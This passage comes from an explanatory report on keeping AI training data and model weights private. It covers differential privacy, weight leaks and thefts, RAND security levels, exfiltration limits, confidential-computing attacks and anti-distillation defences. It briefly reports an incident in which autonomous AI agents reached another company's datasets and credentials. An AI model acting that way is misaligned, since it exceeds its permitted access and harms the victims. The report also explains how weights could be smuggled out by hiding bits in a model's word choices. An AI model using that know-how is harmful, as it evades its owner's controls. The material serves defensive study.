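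Google has since put the new design into production, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Phones now upload the training data itself, in encrypted form. Servers process it in a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-isolated area that shields code and data from the machine's operator. The system works as follows:

1. The phone obtains an encryption key from a key service, which also runs in protected hardware. It checks a public log for the service's software and for the programs that may use the data.
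2. The phone encrypts its data and uploads it, tied to those programs.
3. The key service gives the decryption key only to protected hardware running one of the approved programs.
4. The program trains the model and releases results only after adding noise for differential privacy.

Outsiders can read the programs in the log and check that they add the noise. The keys also expire, for example after 30 days, so that nobody can decrypt the data later.

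The new system reached more phones in less time, because a phone only has to upload its data once and the servers do the training. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones in 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. An English model took three weeks to train, while its predecessor took two months. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one and corrected its suggestions about as often.

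So far, Google has trained models of up to 10 million weights this way, a hundredth of the size of VaultGemma, which is itself a small language model. Users also have to trust the hardware more than before, because someone who broke into it and obtained the keys could read the training examples directly, whereas the old servers received only gradients. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected hardware has known security limitations.

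### Limiting the effect of one record

Keeping the data secret during training does not prevent the finished model from revealing it. *Differential privacy* addresses this by making the result of training almost as likely without any particular record as with it. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the standard definition. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

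$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger protection. The number $\delta$ (delta) is roughly the probability that the limit set by $\varepsilon$ fails, and owners choose a tiny value for it.

If $\delta$ is negligible, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was in the training set by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 2$, this factor is about 7.4. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was included, or at odds of 1 to 1, can reach odds of at most 7.4 to 1, which is about 88%. The table gives the highest belief an attacker can justify at other values of $\varepsilon$.

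| $\varepsilon$ | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

The limit holds whatever the attacker already knows, even if they have the weights and every other record in the dataset. Real attackers usually know less than this and learn less than the limit allows. But at $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit alone guarantees very little, so the owner has to test the model to find out how much it leaks.

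### Clipping and noise

The usual method is *DP-SGD*, which adds two operations to the ordinary training step. The program first clips each example's gradient, shortening it to length $C$ if it is longer. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to the sum of the clipped gradients, where $\sigma$ is a number the owner chooses.

Suppose that the hospital's model has only two weights, a batch contains three X-rays, and $C = 1$.

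| X-ray | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fracture | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Healthy wrist | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| Rare bone disease | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Without clipping, the gradients would add up to (3.6, 3.5), mostly from the patient with the rare disease. After clipping, the sum is (1.2, 0.3). With $\sigma = 0.5$, the program might draw the noise (0.3, −0.4) and add it to the sum to get (1.5, −0.1). The program then divides the result by three and moves the weights in the opposite direction, as in ordinary training.

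The noise hides how much the rare X-ray contributed, but it has also reversed the direction of the change to the second weight. With 3,000 similar X-rays, the sum would be (1,200, 300), and the same noise would hardly matter. Private training therefore needs very large batches. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences of text, with $\sigma$ at about 0.61.

Each training step reveals a little about the records in its batch, so the owner has to calculate the total privacy loss over all of training. VaultGemma took 100,000 steps, but each step used only a small random sample of the data, about one sequence in 25,000 if Google drew on the whole dataset of 13 trillion tokens. An attacker doesn't know which steps used a given sequence, so the same amount of noise gives a lower $\varepsilon$.

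This calculation is valid only if the program samples that way. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most implementations shuffle the data and go through it in order, but the reported $\varepsilon$ is calculated as if they had sampled at random. Shuffling gives a weaker guarantee, so the published figure can be too low. VaultGemma's developers used a close approximation of random sampling and accounted for it.

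Ertan and van Dijk also proved that an owner cannot reduce the noise much without giving up the guarantee. For one pass through shuffled data in $M$ steps, the noise level $\sigma$ has to be at least $1/\sqrt{2 \ln M}$, or an attacker can do much better than guessing. With 100,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.21. Below it, by their formula, an attacker could correctly decide at least 73% of the time whether a record was used. However, this attacker sees the noisy update from every step, while someone who steals the finished model sees only the final weights. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limitation to this strict assumption, not to DP-SGD itself.

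### What privacy costs in quality

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights. It was then the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its developers guarantee an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. They compared it with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and with a similar Google model trained without differential privacy.

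| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The gap is largest on general knowledge, where VaultGemma's score was less than a third of Gemma 3's. In return, the developers detected no memorisation. When they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, it never produced the next 50 tokens or a close variant. Every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages.

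The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, not a person or a whole document. If a document appears seven times in the training data, each copy counts separately. For a group of $k$ records, the general rule weakens the limit to $k\varepsilon$ and increases $\delta$, so the seven copies together get an $\varepsilon$ of 14. With an $\varepsilon$ that high, an attacker could in principle become almost certain that the document was in the training data. An owner of medical records would need a guarantee that covers all of a patient's data, which takes more noise.

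Ramesh and colleagues later found that private models also make more false statements. They had several models write Wikipedia-style articles and used software to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though GPT-2 is older than the articles and VaultGemma probably trained on them.

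They then fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on new articles about AI products. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims on these subjects were supported. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The model had learned little or nothing about the new products, even with privacy guarantees too weak to offer much protection.

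A further experiment helps explain why. The researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At $\varepsilon = 30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, the model learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances.

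This is a serious drawback for owners of specialist data, because a fact known to only a few experts appears in only a few records, and DP-SGD cannot distinguish a rare fact about medicine from a rare fact about a patient.

*LLM-CEG* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a very small study, in which researchers fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, a small language model, on 300 sentences from patient records. The private versions predicted general text better than the ordinary one, which was fitted too closely to the 300 sentences. But predicting general text well doesn't show that a model learned anything useful from the records, and Ramesh and colleagues found that good predictions do not guarantee accurate facts.

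Differential privacy does much less harm to a model that relies only on patterns many people share, such as Gboard's. Google measures Gboard's privacy budget on another scale, zCDP, and its best new English model used 0.215, down from 0.641 for the old one. By the standard conversion, with a $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$, these figures correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7 and 8.3. Even at 4.7, an attacker's belief could rise from 50% to 99% in the worst case. However, the limit covers everything a phone contributes, which is far more than the 770 words that VaultGemma's limit covers.

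### Other ways to keep records out of a model's answers

Owners who find this too costly have several alternatives, none of which offers the same guarantee without the same cost.

An owner can train a generator on the real records, then train the final model on the records it invents, called *synthetic data*. But the generator may reproduce real records, as Olmo 2 reproduced close variants of its fine-tuning examples. Training the generator with differential privacy limits this copying, but the generator then tends to write more false statements, which the final model learns. Researchers had proposed using private models to produce synthetic data, which is partly why Ramesh and colleagues chose their fine-tuning experiments.

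With *retrieval*, the records stay in a searchable store and the model never trains on them. When a user asks a question, software finds the most relevant records and adds them to the model's input. The owner can delete a record at any time and decide which users may search which records. The main weakness is that the model receives the original text, so a user may be able to make it repeat a record word for word. Someone could also steal the whole dataset from the store.

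Adding noise to the search has so far made answers much less accurate. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the scores that measure how well each record matches the question. In one set of tests, the share of correct answers fell from 55% without noise to 39% at $\varepsilon = 1$. It recovered to 52% at $\varepsilon = 100$, where the privacy guarantee is practically worthless. Each question also uses up more of the privacy budget, whereas a privately trained model can answer any number of questions with no further loss of privacy.

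*Output filters* check a model's answers and block those that match the training data. They are inexpensive, but a filter that looks for exact copies misses a paraphrase or a record with one altered detail. VaultGemma's developers cite a 2023 paper by Ippolito and colleagues whose title states that preventing verbatim memorisation "gives a false sense of privacy". Filters also offer no protection against a thief who has the weights.

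Finally, an owner can try to delete a record from a trained model, which researchers call *unlearning*. The reliable method is to train the model again without the record. This is easy for a small fracture detector but very expensive for a leading language model. Faster methods adjust the existing weights, but it is hard to verify that they have removed the information rather than just stopped the model from repeating it in tests. Thaker and colleagues (2025), cited in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), call the standard unlearning tests for language models "weak measures of progress". Unlearning also doesn't affect copies of the weights that others already have.

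### Protecting a record and protecting a dataset

Differential privacy protects a patient much better than it protects the hospital. It requires that the model barely change if the hospital leaves out one of its 200,000 X-rays. For a group of X-rays, $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by the size of the group, so $\varepsilon = 2$ for one X-ray becomes 400,000 for the whole dataset, which is too large to provide any protection. No method could give the whole dataset meaningful protection of this kind, because a model that was almost the same with or without the dataset would have learned almost nothing from it.

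A rival clinic can therefore still copy a privately trained fracture detector by training a model on its answers. Those answers are useful because they reflect what thousands of fractures have in common, which DP-SGD is designed to preserve. The noise DP-SGD adds may make the detector less accurate and the copy slightly worse, but that would also make the detector worse for the hospital's paying customers.

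The guarantee does carry over to the copy, because nobody can use a privately trained model to learn more about a patient in its training set than $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ allow, unless they have another source of information. If the clinic copies the detector, the hospital loses its advantage, but its patients are still as well protected as they were with the original.

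## How are the weights protected where the model runs?

An owner with good security can probably stop ordinary criminals from copying weights off its own servers, but probably can't stop the most capable states. Weights are much less safe on someone else's machines. The two best-known leaks began with copies that the owner had given to others.

### What has leaked so far

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and sent copies to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, as James Vincent reported in The Verge's *Meta's Powerful AI Language Model Has Leaked Online* (2023). Many people outside Meta already had the files, so nobody had to break into the company to leak them.

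The French developer Mistral lost a model in a similar way in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early-access customer, according to Carl Franzen's *Mistral CEO Confirms 'Leak' of New Open Source AI Model* (2024). The leaked copy was a compressed version of an older model, but it was good enough for users to compare it with GPT-4. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, or arguably two, based on these two cases.

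Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 1,000 confidential files by uploading them to a personal account over about a year from May 2022, according to an indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The list of stolen material does not include any model's weights.

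A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. The United States has since imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

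The closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights by intruders happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. Criminals used the company's internal credentials to get into some customers' accounts. Fireworks first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. On 9 November it revised this to say the breach had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, takes "incomplete models" to mean unfinished weights. It is unclear from the wording whether the attackers copied them and whether copies would be usable.

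Fireworks had a second breach on 24 October. The attackers got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

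The attackers probably weren't looking for models. Fireworks links the breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal the credentials for an AI service and resell access to it while the victim pays. Google's investigators have seen this cost a victim more than $100,000 in one day. Using someone else's account is simpler for these criminals than stealing the weights, because they would need expensive hardware to run a large model themselves.

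No leading developer has publicly confirmed that an intruder copied the weights of a finished model, but this is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Copying leaves the original file in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and an owner who does notice has reasons to keep quiet.

### RAND's five security levels

How much security a model needs depends on who wants to steal it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes in 2024 and defined a security level to match each.

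| Security level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A major criminal group, or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
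| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The RAND study identified 38 ways to get at the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. The estimates are rough averages of opinions from interviews with 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed considerably. Nobody has measured how often real attackers get past each level.

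RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres. A data centre that met them could plausibly stop the kind of attack level 5 is meant to withstand, but would not be certain to.

The classes also depend on skilled work being expensive, which may be changing. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials, carrying out the whole attack itself (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI later found that the agents were probably its own. If software can do the work of a team of hackers, one person with a small budget might manage an attack that RAND expected only from a major criminal group.

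RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the method to the know-how behind models, listing 44 ways to steal it and defining another five levels. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because a thief can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

Developers rarely say which of RAND's levels they have reached. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to apply its own "ASL-3" security standard with the release of Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that single out the company. This roughly corresponds to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's level 2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research.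 These recommendations are for future models and don't show that Google has reached those levels. Outsiders cannot easily check either company's security, partly because publishing the details would help attackers.

### Controls on a server

The simplest control is to encrypt the stored weights and keep the key somewhere else, so that someone who steals a disk or a backup can't read the weights. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so anyone who controls the server can normally read them from its memory.

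Each additional copy of the weights gives attackers another target. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. This is practical because most employees can do their work by sending the model inputs through an interface that has no command for copying the weights. The model's architecture is harder to keep secret, since many engineers need to know it and one of them could memorise it.

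Owners can also require two people to approve any access to the raw weights. Suppose that each employee with access has a 1% chance per year of turning thief or losing their credentials to one. If these events are independent and two compromised employees always work together, the chance that someone can copy the weights during the year is as follows:

| Employees with access | One person is enough | Two people must approve |
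|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

The second approval helps much more when few people have access. The actual risk is higher than these figures because one attack can capture several employees' credentials, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. Rules for staff are also easy to get around if nobody checks that they are followed. While Ding was in China promoting his own company, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office, according to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

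The software that runs the model also needs protection, since it handles the weights and messages from outside. In November 2025, the security company Oligo reported the same serious flaw in several widely used programs of this kind (The Hacker News, *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks*, 2025). The programs accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, and unpacked them with a Python tool called pickle. A pickle message can contain instructions that the computer carries out while unpacking it. An attacker who could reach the connection could therefore run any program on the server, including one that copies the weights.

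Meta fixed the flaw in its own software in October 2024, but by then other developers had copied the unsafe code or repeated the mistake. Nvidia and Modular had repaired their programs by the time of the report. One Microsoft research project was still unprotected, and the fixes to the popular program SGLang were incomplete. An owner can harden such software by removing unneeded features, authenticating every connection, and running the part that receives messages separately from the part that holds the weights.

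Companies that rent space on a shared platform also depend on the barriers between customers. Researchers from the security company Wiz got into other customers' data on all three platforms they tested, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They uploaded malicious models, broke out of the containers (software partitions) meant to isolate them, and reached private models, datasets and code, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The platforms fixed the flaws, but Wiz still considers containers too weak to separate one customer from another.

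### Limiting outgoing data

A large model has one advantage over most secrets, which is that its file takes a long time to send. If a file has $S$ bytes and the connection carries $R$ bits per second, the transfer takes

$$T = \frac{8S}{R}$$

seconds. One terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network, a thief needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the owner limits all outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about 93 days, which gives the owner time to notice.

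| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| Largest LLaMA model of 2023 | 130 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| Small image model | 100 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |

Compression weakens this defence considerably. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but rounding the weights to 4 bits makes the file four times smaller, and the model usually still works well. The thief can accept some loss of quality, as users of the leaked Mistral model did. If the owner made the model by fine-tuning a public one, the thief may need only the changes. Many companies fine-tune by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which can be as small as 100 megabytes for a model a thousand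 times larger.

For the same reason, the limit doesn't protect a hospital's fracture detector if the model is a small file, and it wouldn't have stopped Ding. According to the first indictment, he copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them.

The owner of a commercial model also has to send answers to customers. Suppose a service sends its users a total of 5 million tokens per second, at about 4 bytes per token. Its normal traffic is then 160 megabits per second, so a limit of 1 megabit per second would shut the service down. A thief who could use all 160 megabits per second would need only 14 hours to send a terabyte.

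The owner can allow only text through, but a thief who controls the server can hide data in the text. At many points in an answer, several next words are about equally plausible, and the thief can use the choice between them to encode a 0 or a 1. The thief then collects the answers through an ordinary customer account and reassembles the file. If hidden data makes up 1% of the service's traffic, the terabyte takes 58 days to send, and the compressed version about two weeks.

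Rinberg and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence against this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*. A separate, trusted machine runs the model again on a sample of the requests, with the same random numbers, and checks whether it would have chosen the same words. The match is never perfect, because small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic sometimes change a word, so a thief can still hide a little data among the differences. On an open model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%, which would make the theft more than 200 times slower. At that rate, the 14 hours in the example would become nearly four months. But the trusted machine needs its own copy of the weights, and the owner has to pay for the additional computing.

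Owners also have to exempt some transfers from the limit, because they need to move weights between data centres at full speed, for example to install a new model. An attacker may try to disguise a theft as one of these transfers. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data as part of its new standard. A low limit is also of little use unless someone investigates unusual traffic, because an unnoticed thief can wait 93 days.

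### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* protects weights while a model is running. It uses trusted execution environments, the hardware-isolated areas in which Google trains its keyboard models. The owner can use one to run a model on a rented server without letting the server's operator read the weights. The critical step is deciding when to release the key that decrypts them:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service that the owner controls. The service has a list of approved programs.
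2. The server loads the program that will run the model into the protected area. The processor *measures* it by computing a fingerprint, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the code.
3. The key service sends the server a random number that it has never used before. The protected area creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
4. The processor puts the fingerprint, the random number and the temporary public key into a statement. It signs the statement with a secret key that belongs to that individual chip. The signed statement is called an *attestation*.
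5. The key service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. It also checks that the fingerprint is on its list, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the processor has the latest security updates.
6. If everything is correct, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the protected area has the matching private key, so only the approved program can decrypt the weights.

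The random number stops a dishonest operator from reusing an old attestation, and the temporary key stops the operator from intercepting the weights' key in transit. If the operator adds a line of code that saves the weights to disk, the program's fingerprint changes and the service does not release the weights' key.

A large model runs mostly on graphics processors, so they have to be protected too. Nvidia has offered this protection since its H100 chip. The graphics processor produces its own attestation, which the owner checks together with the one from the server's main processor. Data travels encrypted between the two chips.

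Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the approved program had the pickle flaw, an attacker could take it over once it had the key and make it send out the weights. Confidential computing also does not protect against distillation, because customers still receive the model's answers.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on this hardware, each using a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts whatever it stores in memory, but to save time and space, current designs always encrypt the same data at the same location in the same way. An attacker who watches the connection can therefore recognise repeated values, and one who can interfere with it may be able to replace new data with old.

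| Attack | Protected hardware affected | Type of memory | Approximate cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |

TEE.fail matters most for large models because it works on DDR5, the memory in newer servers. WireTap and TEE.fail both recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can forge an attestation for a program running on an unprotected computer. The owner's key service finds a valid signature and an approved fingerprint, and sends the attacker the key to the weights. TEE.fail showed that a forged attestation could also defeat Nvidia's protection, even though the attack did not break into the graphics processor itself.

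Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to withstand this kind of physical attack, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical security at the data centre, together with protections such as Intel's, reduced the risk to its chips. Changing how a processor encrypts its memory generally requires a new processor, so owners of existing servers have to rely on locks, guards and checks on staff.

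These attacks require access to the inside of a server. In a large cloud provider's data centre, this probably means bribing or planting an employee, or tampering with the machine before it is delivered. Confidential computing therefore still protects well against a hacker who takes over the operator's software remotely. The owner can also release keys only to particular machines in known data centres, so a signing key stolen from another server is useless.

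### On a customer's own servers

A vendor who installs a model on a customer's servers, such as a hospital's, cannot rely on the customer's security to protect the weights, because the customer's administrators may steal them. A single employee of one customer was enough to cause the Mistral leak.

Confidential computing is attractive because it lets the vendor encrypt the weights and control the key. This prevents an administrator from simply copying the file, but the administrator can open the server without time pressure, and the equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000. The attack takes considerable skill, and few hospitals would have staff who could do it, but a well-funded competitor that bought the product to copy it could hire someone who can.

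The vendor can limit its potential losses by withholding its newest model or installing only a smaller one that does what the customer needs. It can also have the software request a new key every day, which lets the vendor cut off a customer who breaks the contract but does not help once someone has copied the decrypted weights. Some vendors can instead run the model on their own servers and have the customer remove names and other identifying details before sending data. This protects the weights better, but the customer gives up some of the privacy it wanted from its own installation.

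### On phones and other devices

Models on phones are even easier to copy. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues (2021) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all, so anyone could download the app, unpack it and take the model. Most of the models they extracted were commercial products for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards.

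Other apps encrypted their models, but an app has to decrypt a model before using it, and the phone's owner can observe this. Sun and colleagues ran protected apps, searched their memory with simple tools, and recovered models from 66% of those they tested. If that rate applied to all the protected apps, a thief could copy the models from about 80% of all apps that contained them, including the unprotected ones. The study is five years old, and the share of unprotected apps may have fallen since, but apps that rely on encryption alone still have this weakness.

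Phones have protected areas too, but these are usually small and cannot use the chips that make a model fast. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that running a whole network inside a protected area can make it up to 50 times slower. Researchers therefore tried to shield only the most important layers and run the rest on the phone's ordinary processors.

Zhang and colleagues tested these partial designs and found them less secure than their inventors believed. Most such models start from a public one, and fine-tuning changes many of the layers only slightly. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public image model to find skin cancer and shields the last few layers. A thief can copy the visible layers from the phone, fill the gap with the corresponding layers of the public model, and train the result on a small number of the app's answers. Since most of the network is already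 close to the original, this takes much less data than copying the model from its answers alone. Choosing which layers to shield is also hard, because the best choice varies with the model and the data.

The researchers proposed deciding what to shield before training. The company leaves the public model unchanged outside the protected area and trains only small additional parts, which stay inside it. Outside the protected area, a thief then sees only what they could already download. In the researchers' tests, this protected the model as well as shielding all of it, with no loss of accuracy and much less delay than earlier designs that shielded only part of the model. The method works only for models built on a public one, and it still depends on the protected area being secure against someone who physically holds the device.

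Few of these ideas have reached ordinary apps. Nayan and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, tested published attacks and defences on models from real products. They compared how reproducible each method was and how much computing and battery power it used, and described a wide gap between research and practice. An app developer has to support hundreds of kinds of phone, many without a suitable protected area, and users are much more likely to notice a slow app or a drained battery than a stolen model. For a model that cost millions to train, it is usually safer to keep the weights on a server and let the phone send queries.

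## How can copying through answers be made harder?

A model's owner can make copying through answers slower and more expensive, but can't prevent it while still giving customers useful answers. Large developers now hide their models' reasoning and ban whole networks of accounts at once. They report that copiers collect far less data than before. It is harder to tell how much weaker the resulting copies are.

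### Returning less detail

The owner of a classifier can return only the most likely label. The hospital's fracture detector would then answer "fracture" or "no fracture" without a probability. This helps a bank with a very small model, because a thief can no longer solve for the weights from a handful of answers. It does little against someone who trains a copy, since Shafran and colleagues found that the probabilities helped only attackers with few examples.

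Withholding the probability would make it harder for radiologists to decide which scans to check first. Rounding it would affect them less but also do less to prevent copying, as in the earlier example of the bank.

Restrictions inconvenience honest customers least when they remove something few customers need. For example, few honest customers probably noticed the change OpenAI made to its interface after the attack by Carlini and colleagues.

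An owner can also give false answers to inputs that look nothing like the training data, as Shafran and colleagues did in their experiments. This would be dangerous in a hospital, because an X-ray of a patient with a rare bone disease also looks nothing like the training data. It would be safer to give no answer and refer the scan to a radiologist, and a copier would learn just as little.

### Limits on each customer

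A *rate limit* caps the number of queries a customer can send in a given time. It suits the hospital well because a clinic that takes 100 X-rays a day has no honest reason to send many more, and at that rate it would need about five and a half years to get answers for 200,000 images. The hospital also knows its customers by name, so one clinic can't easily pose as many customers to get around the limit.

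Anyone can open a chatbot account, and a copier can open thousands. The table shows how few requests each account sent on average in three campaigns. The figures for the first campaign come from Anthropic's February disclosure, and those for the other two come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, which also covers Anthropic's report of September 2026.

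| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, to Claude | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot AI, to Claude, in ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Attempts on OpenAI's models, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4 |

An ordinary customer could easily send four requests in two days, or 56 in ten days, so a limit low enough to stop these accounts would have made the service useless to everyone else.

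The owner can also demand *proof-of-work*, which makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives each answer. If each puzzle takes one second, someone with 20 questions waits 20 seconds, while the 16 million exchanges in the table would have taken about 4,400 hours of computing. At 5 cents an hour for one processor core, that comes to about $220, which is trivial next to the price of the answers. The owner could set harder puzzles for customers whose queries reveal more about the model, but it would then have to tell copiers from honest customers. Any honest customer it misjudged would wait longer and use more battery power.

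### Finding the copiers

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, a study of defences for language models, says that a provider cannot tell a copier's question about a programming error from anyone else's. Providers therefore look for connections between accounts. In February, Anthropic described accounts that followed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, apparently to spread the load and avoid detection.

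By linking related accounts, a provider can find many more than it first noticed. OpenAI started from the 4,000 users who had sent the suspicious requests in July and found related activity in a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. A provider can then ban the whole cluster, including accounts that have sent very few requests.

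In their advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made three recommendations to American AI companies:

1. detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour;
2. subtly change the responses to suspected copiers, so that they gain less from them;
3. share intelligence with other developers, cloud platforms and the resellers that give access to several models.

To detect copying, the agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, individual accounts with the traffic of a large company, and subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Subscriptions have a fixed monthly price, and the agencies say Chinese developers buy them in bulk and share them among their staff.

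Honest customers can look much like people copying a model. A university may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card and connect them all through one network. A programmer who runs an automated coding tool on the first day of a subscription may use up the allowance within hours. If companies share intelligence about suspected copying, a customer whom one company wrongly flags could lose access to several services.

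The agencies recommend sharing information because copiers spread their requests over several providers, none of which can see the whole campaign. OpenAI says it shares technical signs of copying with other developers. It also passed its findings from July to government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

Detecting copying quickly matters as much as detecting it accurately. Anthropic says it has sometimes banned a network less than two hours after a campaign began, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Moonshot AI's network in the table averaged 30,000 requests a day, so a ban after two hours would have limited it to about 2,500. The copier can still open new accounts, so OpenAI has also tightened its sign-up controls.

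### Hiding the reasoning

For a language model, the most valuable detail to withhold is the reasoning trace, because the finished answers don't contain the false starts and corrections that led to them. But withholding it also means that honest users can't check the reasoning. A summary shown instead may skip the step where the model went wrong, and a programmer trying to find out why an automated tool deleted a file has less evidence to work from.

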